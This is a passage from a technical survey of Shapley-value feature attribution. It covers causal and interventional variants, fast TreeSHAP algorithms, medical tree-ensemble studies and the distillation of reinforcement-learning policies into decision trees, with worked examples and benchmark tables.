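In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argued that the right choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. Interventional values are true to the model, while conditional values are true to the data.

Their example for the model is a bank that predicts whether applicants will default on a loan. They replaced each applicant's features with the average values one by one, starting with the feature that had the largest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. As in the test by Janzing and colleagues, this was bound to happen, because in a linear model the interventional value is the change produced by setting a feature to its mean. The interventional value is still the relevant quantity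 for someone who wants to know what would change the bank's decision.

One experiment, which aimed to learn about the data rather than the model, used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The first linear model tended to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because the ignored genes also got credit. But interventional values did about as well with a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the calculations behind the conditional values took six hours. So even when the aim is to learn about the world, it may be easier to change the model than the attribution method.

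Several later proposals combine the two approaches. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates the effect of the model from the effect of correlations between features. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies the output by the probability of the input before dividing the result among the features, so that impossible inputs count for little. The attributions then sum to a difference between these products, which is harder to interpret than a difference between two action probabilities.

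### Causal Shapley values

The pole's angle and velocity may be correlated because one affects the other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines a coalition's output as the average output after setting the known features by intervention and letting the effects spread to the other features. The intervention is on the pole itself, rather than on the model's inputs as in Janzing and colleagues' method.

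Suppose the angle and velocity are correlated only because leaning right makes the pole turn right. Setting the angle above 0 then raises the chance of a velocity above 0 to 75%, but setting the velocity leaves the chance of an angle above 0 at 40%. These match the outputs of the angle-first tree, so the causal attributions are 0.525 for the angle and 0.175 for the velocity. If the velocity affects the angle instead, the attributions are 0.3 and 0.4, as in the velocity-first tree. If a third factor, such as wind, causes the whole correlation, they equal the interventional 0.4 and 0.3. In this example, path-dependent TreeSHAP in effect treats the feature at the root as the cause of the other one. But learning algorithms choose the root for its predictive power, regardless of which feature causes the other.

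The method can also split an attribution into direct and indirect parts. If the angle affects the velocity, 0.4 of the angle's 0.525 attribution comes directly from its role in the policy and 0.125 from its effect on the velocity.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses causal knowledge differently, averaging only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. If the angle is the cause, only one ordering remains, and the attributions are 0.45 and 0.25, the same as the Saabas values of the angle-first tree. The method gives up symmetry, so a cause can receive credit that its effect would otherwise share.

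An error in the causal graph can make the causal values wrong. Even with the right graph, the recorded data may not be enough to determine what an intervention would do, for instance if an unmeasured factor affects both a feature and the outcome. Witter and colleagues proved that if the data and the graph determine the effect of setting each feature alone, they also determine the effect of setting any combination. Four features therefore require four checks instead of one for each of the 16 coalitions. Their 2026 algorithm computes the causal values exactly, under the name do-Shapley.

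Their method assumes a graph without loops. A pole doesn't easily fit this assumption, since its velocity changes its angle, gravity then changes its velocity, and the policy's pushes affect both. Treating each feature at each moment as a separate variable removes the loops, but the graph soon becomes large.

### Features that could not have changed the decision

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed that features irrelevant to a decision can have non-zero Shapley values, and that relevant features can have Shapley values of zero. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take.

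The pole policy is enough to test the first part. In a state with an angle below 0 and a velocity above 0, the policy pushes left, and it would do so at any velocity. The velocity's interventional attribution for a push to the right is still ½[(0.4 − 0.3) + (0 − 0)] = 0.05, and its conditional attribution is 0.15. The positive attribution is correct as an average, because a velocity above 0 makes a push to the right more likely when the angle is unknown. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know which readings settled the decision.

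A relevant feature can get an attribution of zero even in a very simple controller. Suppose a controller applies 1 unit of torque when switch A is on. When A is off, it applies 0 units if switch B is on and 4 if B is off. All four settings are equally likely, and both switches are currently on. A being on is enough to guarantee the output of 1. Learning that A is on lowers the expected torque from 1.5 to 1 if B is unknown, and raises it from 0.5 to 1 if B is known. A's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is 0, while B's is −0.5. Because the switches are independent, interventional and conditional Shapley values are the same here, so choosing one over the other doesn't avoid the problem.

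One fix is to change the characteristic function so that a coalition scores 1 if its values guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. Switch A then gets 1 and B gets 0. In general, a feature gets a nonzero value only if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, because only such a feature can turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one. For the original push to the right, the pole's angle and velocity get 1/2 each.

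The repair requires a guarantee that holds for every combination of the other features, including impossible ones, which can be very hard to verify for a large neural network. It also treats a feature that leaves a 1% chance of a different action the same as one that leaves a 90% chance. A milder repair scores a coalition by the probability that the decision stays the same. This fixes the torque example, but for a policy with two actions the score is just the probability of the chosen action, so the irrelevant velocity still gets −0.05 or −0.15 for the push to the left.

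Huang and Marques-Silva are right that Shapley values can't identify the features that were sufficient for a decision. An engineer who needs those features should look for a minimal sufficient set directly. For a single small tree, the features on the path to the leaf are a sufficient set, and the engineer can try removing some to make it minimal.

### When the policy produces the data

All of these averages use recorded states, which depend partly on the policy. If the pole's 100 states had been spread evenly over the four combinations, all the methods would give 0.375 to each feature. A different starting position or a rougher track could change the recorded states, and therefore the attributions, without any change to the policy.

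Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional values, although their framework also allows interventional ones. Conditional values suit an observer who wants to know what they can infer from a reading about the agent's next action. However, retraining the agent in one part of its environment can change the conditional attributions in another, because the agent now arrives there by different routes. Interventional values, computed for both versions of a policy with the same background states, are better for checking whether the new version uses the angle differently. Any difference then comes from the policies, though the new version may never visit some of those states.

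Sensor faults are another reason to use interventional values. If the angle sensor sticks while the velocity sensor keeps working, the policy receives combinations of readings that never occurred in the recorded data. An engineer needs to test these combinations, which are the mixtures that Frye and colleagues criticise.

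## Medical tree ensembles and the race to compute TreeSHAP faster

Lundberg and colleagues applied TreeSHAP to models of hundreds or thousands of trees on three medical problems. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020.

| Data | Cases | Features | What the model predicts | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health survey, 1971–1974 | 14,407 people | 79 | Risk of death over about 20 years | 6,765, up to 4 levels deep |
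| Chronic kidney disease | 3,939 patients, 10,745 visits | 333 | Kidney failure within four years | 2,300, up to 5 levels deep |
| Hospital records | 147,000 procedures | 2,185 | Time the patient spends in the operating room | 530, up to 10 levels deep |

All three models use gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They were more accurate than a linear model and a neural network on every data set, though the lead over the network on the kidney data could be due to chance (P = 0.08).

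To show how much time an exact algorithm saves, Lundberg and colleagues estimated how long sampling would take. They required each estimate's standard deviation to be below 1% of the tenth-largest attribution. Explaining the kidney data would then have taken almost two days of processor time, and computing interactions between pairs of features would have taken more than three years. These figures understate the time sampling needs because they assume a single background case. But the required precision is very strict. Allowing ten times the error would require only a hundredth of the samples, cutting two days to about half an hour.

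### The 21 metrics

Lundberg and colleagues also compared eight explanation methods on 21 metrics, using three kinds of model trained on the kidney data. Eighteen of the metrics rank the features by their attributions for one prediction, keep or remove the top ones, and measure the effect on the model. The ranking can start with the most positive attributions, the most negative or the largest in absolute value. Hidden features are replaced with their mean values, values from random training cases, or values estimated from the visible features. The 18 metrics cover every combination of these choices.

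One metric keeps a growing share of the features that raised a patient's predicted risk the most and sets the others to their means. The faster the predicted risk rises, the better the score. The other three metrics are running time, completeness and consistency.

TreeSHAP had the best overall performance. It also came first on two simulated data sets with 60 features. The published charts for those data sets show 13 metrics, each rescaled from the worst method to the best, so they don't show how large the differences were.

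Completeness and consistency favour Shapley methods because they are among the properties that define Shapley values. Lundberg and colleagues graded each method's consistency by its theoretical guarantees rather than measuring it. Running time favours an algorithm written for trees. Four more metrics record the model's average output when hidden features are filled in from random training cases. That average is the interventional characteristic function, so Shapley values computed from it have an advantage on these metrics, though they may not score best.

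### The 12 user-study scenarios

The survey that compared attributions with human judgement used 33 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw four models that computed a "sickness score" from fever, cough and headache. Fever and cough added 2 points each, and headache added nothing. One model added another 6 points if both fever and cough were present, a second if at least one was, and a third if exactly one was. For each model, the participants divided the scores of three patients among their symptoms. The most common answer counted as the consensus.

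The 12 scenarios were an easier test than their number suggests. The first patient had only a headache, so the score was 0 in all four models. The second had a cough and a headache, so only the cough could get credit. The third had all three symptoms, but fever and cough played identical roles. With a healthy person as the baseline, any method that satisfies completeness, symmetry and nullity gives the same 12 answers. The survey therefore supports those three requirements, but it can't show that people prefer Shapley values to other methods that meet them. Saabas values failed for the third patient in the three models with the extra 6 points.

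### Interaction values

An attribution combines what a feature contributes by itself with what it contributes together with others. SHAP interaction values separate the two. For features $i$ and $j$, the interaction value is

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{2\,(n-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

The expression in brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ when $j$ is known minus its marginal contribution when $j$ is unknown. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. Subtracting all of a feature's interaction values from its attribution leaves its main effect, $\Phi_{ii}$.

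The pole policy is a two-feature AND: it pushes right only when both features are above 0. In the tree that tests the angle first, the output was 0.3 with neither feature known, 0.75 with only the angle known, 0.4 with only the velocity known and 1 with both known. The expression in brackets is therefore 1 − 0.75 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.15, and each feature gets half of this, 0.075, as its share of the interaction.

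| | Angle | Velocity | Sum (the attribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.525 |
| Velocity | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.175 |

Interaction values depend even more than attributions on how one fills in the unknown features. For the same push to the right, the total interaction is 0.4 with the interventional rule and −0.05 with the conditional rule. The conditional value is negative because the two readings are correlated, so each adds slightly less once the other is known. An interaction value alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a policy combines two features in its rules.

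TreeSHAP finds interaction values by running twice for each feature $j$, once with $j$ known and once with it unknown. With $F$ features in the data, this takes $O(TFLD^2)$ time.

In the mortality model, the interaction between age and sex showed that the difference in predicted risk between men and women was largest at about age 60. In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, was also high. Lundberg and colleagues linked this to evidence that inflammation contributes to kidney decline.

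### From single predictions to the whole model

Averaging the absolute attributions over all patients gives a ranking of features for the whole model. In the mortality model, age ranked first and sex second. But an average can't distinguish a small effect on everyone from a large effect on a few people. High blood protein had a low average attribution, yet greatly increased the predicted risk for some individuals. Lundberg and colleagues therefore plotted a row of dots for each feature, with one dot per person. The rare large effects all raised the predicted risk, and they explained this by saying that there are many more ways to die unusually early than to live unusually long.

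A second kind of plot shows a feature's attribution against its value. At a systolic blood pressure of 180, the attribution ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, mostly because the same reading added more risk for younger people. The model predicts the logarithm of the hazard (the death rate at a given moment), so these attributions correspond to multiplying the hazard by about 1.2 to 1.8.

Such plots describe the model's predictions and don't show what treatment would do. In the kidney model, predicted risk began to rise at a blood pressure of about 125. Lundberg and colleagues cite one trial whose long-term follow-up suggested that lower blood pressure helped patients' kidneys. They also cite the SPRINT trial, which randomly assigned patients to a target below 120 or below 140 and found no difference in the progression of kidney disease.

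Patients with similar attributions have similar predictions for similar reasons, so grouping them by attribution can be more useful than grouping them by raw measurements. In the kidney data, two directions accounted for most of the variation in attributions. One followed blood creatinine, a sign of poor filtering, and the other followed urine protein, a sign of kidney damage.

Lundberg and colleagues used the hospital data to show how TreeSHAP can help monitor a model. They trained the model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three, using interventional TreeSHAP to divide the model's error, rather than its prediction, among the features. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The overall error did not visibly change, but the attributions showed that the room 6 feature had gone from reducing the error to increasing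 it.

This test was easier than real monitoring because the researchers knew which of the 2,185 features to inspect. The same plots revealed two problems they hadn't planted. In one, a broken link in the records system had left the type of anaesthesia blank. In the other, new equipment and staffing had shortened a heart procedure, so the model's estimates were no longer accurate. The method needs the true duration of each procedure, so it can find a fault only after the procedure has ended.

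### Sharing and preparing the work

TreeSHAP takes $O(TLD^2)$ time for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and depth $D$, which soon led researchers to develop competing algorithms. Wettenstein and colleagues compare the complexity of the main ones, which all compute path-dependent attributions and therefore give the same answers apart from numerical error.

| Algorithm | Main idea | Time per explanation |
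|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Keep a running list for each path | $O(TLD^2)$ |
| Fast TreeSHAP, version 1 | Do fewer operations at each step | $O(TLD^2)$ |
| GPUTreeShap | Process many paths at once | $O(TLD^2)$ |
| Fast TreeSHAP, version 2, and Woodelf | Prepare part of the calculation in advance | $O(TLD)$, plus preparation exponential in $D$ |
| Linear TreeSHAP | Combine the polynomials of different leaves | $O(TLD)$ |
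| TreeGrad-Shap | Evaluate the integral at up to $\lceil D/2\rceil$ points | $O(TLD)$ |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Evaluate the integral at eight points | $O(TL)$ |

A state affects a leaf's calculation only through which features pass their tests on the path to that leaf. A path with $D$ features has at most $2^D$ combinations of passes and failures, so version 2 of Fast TreeSHAP can precompute the calculation for each one before any state is given. The maximum is 64 combinations at depth 6 and 65,536 at depth 16. Precomputing is therefore worthwhile for many explanations of a shallow tree but impractical for deep trees. Woodelf, which translates trees into Boolean logic, has the same limitation.

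GPUTreeShap leaves the number of operations unchanged but runs them in parallel on a graphics processor. It treats each path from the root to a leaf as a separate task and packs tasks of similar size together so that few lanes are idle. It was about 3.5 to 5 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor for large models, but slower for a model with ten shallow trees. It can't handle trees deeper than 32 levels.

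Linear TreeSHAP reduces the amount of arithmetic by combining the leaves' polynomials. Adding a feature that isn't on the path to a leaf multiplies that leaf's polynomial by $(1+y)$ but doesn't change any feature's Shapley value. Linear TreeSHAP uses these factors to give polynomials from paths of different lengths the same degree, so it can add them and apply the Shapley weights once to the sum instead of once per leaf.

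### Why fast methods can lose accuracy

Linear TreeSHAP multiplies polynomials quickly by storing their values at several points instead of their coefficients. The Shapley weights apply to the coefficients, so the algorithm has to convert the values back, which magnifies rounding errors. For example, $y^{19}$ and $y^{20}$ never differ by more than 0.02 between 0 and 1, so a tiny error in the stored values can cause a large error in the recovered coefficients.

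Li and colleagues measured this with the condition number, the largest factor by which a calculation can magnify a relative error. For Linear TreeSHAP, it was above 100,000 at depth 20, and in theory it grows exponentially with depth. Linear TreeSHAP's final error was up to $10^{15}$ times that of their own TreeGrad-Shap. Linear TreeSHAP's published code reduces the problem by using fewer points where it can, but this increases the running time for one tree from $O(LD)$ to $O(D^3+LD)$.

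Li and colleagues also tried storing the values at points on a circle in the complex plane, where recovering the coefficients doesn't magnify errors. But on deep trees, some numbers then became too small for the computer to represent.

TreeGrad-Shap avoids the polynomial's coefficients by using the integral form of the Shapley value. It computes the integral with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method that takes a weighted sum of the polynomial's values at fixed points. For one tree, TreeGrad-Shap takes $O(LD)$ time, the same as Linear TreeSHAP in theory, without the step that magnifies errors.

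### Eight points

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, by Wettenstein and two colleagues, uses eight quadrature points for every tree. These give exact results for paths with up to 16 different features, which covers ten of the 12 models they tested. The three had each worked on an earlier algorithm: Woodelf, GPUTreeShap and Linear TreeSHAP.

For longer paths the result is approximate, but its error was smaller than the rounding error of single-precision numbers, which have about seven digits. The hardest test model had paths with up to 48 different features, for which an exact rule needs 24 points. Six points were acceptable even for this model, and more than eight brought no practical improvement. The test checked only completeness, so it could miss errors that cancel between features.

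A fixed number of points also suits modern processors, which can apply the same operation to several numbers at once. Wettenstein and colleagues timed 1,000 explanations on an Intel Xeon E5-2698 v4 processor (CPU) and an NVIDIA Tesla V100 graphics processor (GPU):

| Model | TreeSHAP, CPU | Quadrature, CPU | GPUTreeShap, GPU | Quadrature, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 10 trees, depth 6 | 0.004 s | 0.002 s | 0.009 s | 0.001 s |
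| Census income, 1,000 trees, depth 16 | 7.8 s | 1.3 s | 1.6 s | 0.6 s |
| California house prices, 1,000 trees, depth 16 | 29.0 s | 7.7 s | 8.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Pictures of clothing, 10,000 trees, depth 16 | 51.8 s | 5.6 s | 14.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Pictures of clothing, 1,000 trees, depth 52 | 8.3 s | 0.8 s | Too deep | 0.4 s |

The new algorithm on the CPU was faster than GPUTreeShap on the GPU for all three models with 1,000 or more trees of depth 16. Over the 12 models, its median speed on the CPU was 3.8 times that of TreeSHAP. Wettenstein and colleagues used TreeSHAP as the main comparison because they considered its implementation in XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, the fastest available in practice. TreeSHAP's earlier successors had better theoretical complexity but did not run faster.

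The gains were larger for interactions between pairs of features. TreeSHAP repeats its calculation for every feature in the data, but only features on the same path can interact. Quadrature-TreeSHAP considers only those pairs, which made it 4 to 58 times as fast on the CPU. On the GPU it was slower than GPUTreeShap for three of the 11 models with results for both. The CPU version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP has replaced TreeSHAP in XGBoost's code. The SHAP software uses XGBoost's implementation for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so SHAP users get the faster method without changing their code.

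### Choosing the error in advance

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends quadrature to any model that is a sum of products with one factor per feature. The leaves of a tree fit this description, as do several statistical models. The user sets the largest acceptable error, and the method chooses enough quadrature points to meet it before calculating any attributions. Each extra point shrinks the error bound by a roughly constant factor, so the bound falls much faster than the error of sampling.

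The largest example was a Cox model, which predicts a patient's hazard by multiplying one factor per feature. Its features were 396,065 measurements of chemical marks on the DNA of patients with brain tumours. An exact calculation needed 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on an NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics processor. Allowing an error of one millionth reduced this to 41 to 53 points and 0.36 seconds. Neither time includes computing the positions and weights of the points.

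The difficulty comes from explaining the hazard itself. In a Cox model, the logarithm of the hazard is a plain sum, so each interventional attribution takes one subtraction and one multiplication. A user who accepts explanations on the log scale therefore doesn't need quadrature for a Cox model. Lundberg and colleagues explained their mortality model on this scale, but a boosted-tree model like theirs still needs a tree algorithm.

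Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that, for trees, QuadraSHAP, TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP all do the same calculation on a CPU. The three methods differ only in the number of quadrature points and the quality of the code.

### Ranking features without dividing the output

Computing Shapley values faster doesn't help if they don't suit the task. Linear attribution methods can't reliably compare sets of features, so Li and colleagues' TreeGrad-Ranker searches directly for a set with a high score. The score is the model's output when only that set is known, minus its output when only the remaining features are known.

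The method gives each feature a probability of being known, starting at 1/2. It then repeatedly calculates how a small change in each probability would affect the expected score, and adjusts the probabilities to raise that score. A feature's attribution is the average of these effects across the steps. Each step takes $O(L)$ time for one tree. After a single step, the attributions are Banzhaf values, which average a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. The attributions satisfy nullity and symmetry but not linearity, and they don't have to sum to the model's output.

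Li and colleagues tested TreeGrad-Ranker on single trees trained on nine data sets, with 200 predictions per tree. They revealed the features in ranked order and averaged the tree's output over the steps, much as Lundberg and colleagues did when they kept the most positive features. TreeGrad-Ranker scored clearly higher than Shapley values on this metric. It was competitive on a second metric, which starts from the bottom of the ranking and on which a lower output is better. Part of its advantage comes from maximising a quantity closely related to both metrics.

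## Policies made of trees and neural policies copied into trees

TreeSHAP gives exact attributions for the tree it runs on. If an agent acts by following that tree, the attributions explain the agent too. But many trees in reinforcement learning are surrogates, which are copies of a neural policy that still chooses the actions. The attributions are then exact for the surrogate but may be wrong for the neural policy.

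### Training a tree to act

Neural policies learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that raises the expected return. This doesn't work directly on a tree, because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes no action, so the gradient is zero. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, solve this with a method called SYMPOL. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature, but tests only the feature with the highest score. Every test has a definite yes-or-no result when the agent acts, but during learning the algorithm computes gradients as if these choices were smooth. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, adds that standard tree-learning algorithms choose one test at a time, starting at the root, while gradient descent adjusts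 all the tests together.

Training a tree this way is less stable than training a network, since a new test at the root can redirect most of the states. SYMPOL therefore collects more and more experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. Marton and colleagues compared the average returns of SYMPOL trees, neural networks and trees copied from those networks:

| Environment | SYMPOL tree | Neural network | Copied tree, up to 8 levels |
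|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −80 | −72 | −75 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | −57 | 241 | −150 |
| MountainCar (driving out of a valley) | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| Pendulum (swinging up a pole) | −323 | −191 | −854 |

The SYMPOL trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning, compared with 292 for the copied trees. They did much better than the copies on Pendulum, but no tree performed nearly as well as the network on LunarLander.

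A SYMPOL leaf contains a probability for each action or, for continuous actions, a mean action. TreeSHAP can divide either value among the features. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP uses counts of how many states follow each branch. Gradient training doesn't require these counts, so an engineer would have to get them by passing recorded states through the finished tree.

Other policies add up the outputs of many trees. In gradient-boosted reinforcement learning, each new tree changes the policy's action scores in the direction that should raise the return. Marton and colleagues exclude such policies from their comparison because people can't interpret hundreds of trees. TreeSHAP is most useful for these policies, although its attributions explain the action scores and not the action probabilities.

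Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used boosted rules to predict the return of each action and matched or beat three standard neural methods in seven classic environments. A rule made of threshold tests works like one path through a tree, so the Shapley formula for a single leaf also applies to it. Marton's thesis describes ensembles in which each tree's weight depends on the input, so one can't explain the trees separately and add up the results.

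### Copying a network into a tree

TreeSHAP can't run on a neural network, but it can run on a tree model trained to imitate the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions using XGBoost to simplify a SHAP analysis of a policy. The most direct way to copy the network is behaviour cloning, which fits a tree to recorded states and the actions the network chose in them.

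The resulting tree has learned only from states that the network visits. One wrong action can take it to an unfamiliar state, where it is likely to make further mistakes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a bound on the resulting loss. If the tree chooses the wrong action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the network visits, and the loss per step is at most 1, the extra loss over $T$ steps is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. With 500 steps and one error per 1,000 states, the bound is 250, compared with 0.5 if each error affected only the step where it occurred.

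An algorithm called DAgger reduces this problem by training the tree on the states that it reaches itself:

1. Run the network and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a tree to these pairs.
3. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute the network's action in each of those states and add the new pairs to the data.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data and repeat from step 3.

VIPER, which builds on DAgger, also takes into account how much each mistake costs. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, give its penalty for the tree's action $\hat\pi(x)$ in state $x$ as

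$$\max_a Q(x,a)-Q\bigl(x,\hat\pi(x)\bigr),$$

where $Q$ is the network's expected return after each action. For the vehicle that follows road signs, a wrong turn at the second junction has a penalty of 9 − (−1) = 10. At the first junction both turns are worth 8, so the penalty is always 0. This makes sense if the tree is going to replace the network. But a tree that turns left at the first junction can't explain why the network turned right, and VIPER does nothing to prevent this.

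The extra states can also distort the explanation. Li, Yu and colleagues point out that the network might never encounter some of them, even though they influence the tree's structure. The extra states also change the branch counts that path-dependent TreeSHAP uses. An engineer can correct the counts by passing only the network's own states through the finished tree, but this doesn't change its structure. Li, Yu and colleagues propose instead training only on the network's states and weighting mistakes by how much harm they do. An optional second penalty is useful for explanation because it applies to every disagreement with the network, including harmless ones.

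### SILVER: Shapley values choose the training states

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses Shapley values to copy a neural policy. Its method, SILVER, computes conditional Shapley values for the policy in every state recorded over 100 episodes. The values for each state form a Shapley vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts these vectors into as many groups as there are actions. SILVER then finds vectors about equally far from the centres of two groups and fits a linear equation to the states they came from. This equation is the boundary between the two actions.

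For a pole-balancing network trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, the resulting policy pushes right unless

$$0.193\,c+0.523\,\dot c+\theta+\dot\theta<0.0014,$$

where $c$ and $\dot c$ are the cart's position and speed, and $\theta$ and $\dot\theta$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre, and the pole leans right by 0.1 but is turning left at 0.2. The sum is then −0.1, so the policy pushes left.

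Li, Siddique and Cao tested rules for three networks, trained with PPO, DQN and A2C. On CartPole, all three rules earned the maximum return of 500 in ten test episodes. On MountainCar, two rules beat their networks and one did slightly worse. The paper reports only returns, not how often the rules and the networks chose the same action.

It is unclear how much the Shapley values contribute. By completeness, the entries of a Shapley vector sum to the number of the chosen action minus the average action number. For a deterministic policy with two actions, only two sums are possible, and each only identifies the action taken. No vector has a sum halfway between them, so a "boundary" state needn't be one where the network is close to switching actions. The paper doesn't compare its results with the same kind of rule fitted directly to the states and actions, which would have shown whether the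 Shapley step helps.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to Atari games. They selected one boundary state for each pair of actions and used the network's action there as the label. This gave 36 training states for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 actions in RoadRunner. In Ms. Pac-Man, one copy agreed with its network in 82.9% of states but played much worse. In RoadRunner, a tree outscored its network despite agreeing with it in only 54.7% of states, so a high return is poor evidence that a copy is faithful.

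### ReShap: Shapley values beside the copy

*ReShap* no longer uses Shapley values to select states. It records 1,000 episodes per environment and fits trees, logistic regressions and linear regressions to all the recorded state-action pairs. It also computes SHAP values for the network in the same states, but these values don't affect the fitted models.

The copies earned the following shares of their networks' returns:

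| Environment and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

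Linear regression does badly because it predicts an action number and rounds it, even though the order of the numbers has no meaning. Logistic regression avoids this by giving each action its own score. On LunarLander with DQN, the tree agreed with the network in 78% of states and the logistic regression agreed in 73%, yet the logistic regression earned over four times as much reward. Agreement counts every state equally, but a few bad decisions can crash the lander.

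The printed trees stop at a depth of three, but the results are for the full trees. The drawings therefore show a simpler policy than the one that achieved the return.

*ReShap* also describes a study in which 50 people worked out a tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states. The participants probably saw the earlier tree from Qian and Zhao's paper, because the questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12. Those values fit that tree, whereas the example path in *ReShap* tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 20 or less. Either way, the study measured whether people can follow a tree, which they could do even if the tree didn't match the network.

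### Same actions, different attributions

Even a copy that agrees with the network in every recorded state can have different attributions. Suppose a neural policy brakes only if the brake light of the car ahead is on and the gap to that car is closing. In 100 recorded states, the gap was closing whenever the light was on. A tree can then copy every recorded action by testing only the light:

| Brake light | Gap | Recorded states | Network | Tree |
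|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Closing | 40 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Off | Closing | 20 | Drives on | Drives on |
| Off | Not closing | 40 | Drives on | Drives on |
| On | Not closing | 0 | Drives on | Brakes |

To explain why the network braked when the light was on and the gap was closing, the interventional rule fills in unknown features from all 100 states. The gap is closing in 60 of them, so the network's output is 0.6 when only the light is known. The light is on in 40, so the output is 0.4 when only the gap is known. It is also 0.4 when neither is known, and 1 when both are. The attributions are therefore

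$$\phi_{\text{light}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.6-0.4)+(1-0.4)\bigr]=0.4,$$

$$\phi_{\text{gap}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.4-0.4)+(1-0.6)\bigr]=0.2.$$

For the tree, knowing the light is enough to raise the output to 1, and knowing the gap never changes it.

| Method | Light | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Network, interventional | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tree, interventional or path-dependent | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network or tree, conditional | 0.467 | 0.133 |

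Someone who ran TreeSHAP on the tree copy would conclude that the network ignores the gap. Conditional attributions are the same for the two policies because they average only over recorded states, where the policies agree. But TreeSHAP doesn't compute conditional attributions in general. If the policies agree on only 99% of recorded states, the state being explained may also be one where they disagree.

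DAgger wouldn't correct this tree. The tree drives exactly like the network in every state that either of them reaches, so running it produces no new kinds of states. A better test is to compare the two policies on the mixed inputs that the interventional rule creates. If the light and the gap come from separately drawn states, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the mixtures combine a light that is on with a gap that isn't closing, and agreement falls to 84%.

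Such a test can also bound the error in the attributions. Suppose the network and the tree disagree on at most a share $d$ of the mixtures for every coalition. Then each output of the characteristic function is off by at most $d$, so each marginal contribution, and therefore each attribution, is off by at most $2d$. Training the tree on the network's actions for these mixtures would reduce $d$, but the tree might need more leaves to cover situations that never occur.

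Agreement on actions also doesn't measure the probabilities the network assigns to them. Braking is the most likely action for both a network that brakes with probability 0.51 and one that brakes with probability 0.99, but their attributions have different totals. To explain the probabilities, the tree has to learn them instead of the actions.

### Reading a small tree instead

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* prunes copied trees with up to 1,024 leaves to make them small enough to read. Its most successful method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes in batches, and then runs the policy again. If the return has fallen too far, the method rejects the cut and tries smaller batches.

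For the pole on a cart, this left a tree with six leaves that performed as well as before. The tree has only five tests, so reading them tells an engineer more than a ranking of features that depends on how TreeSHAP fills in missing values. A version of LunarLander with continuous actions was harder to simplify:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
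| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |

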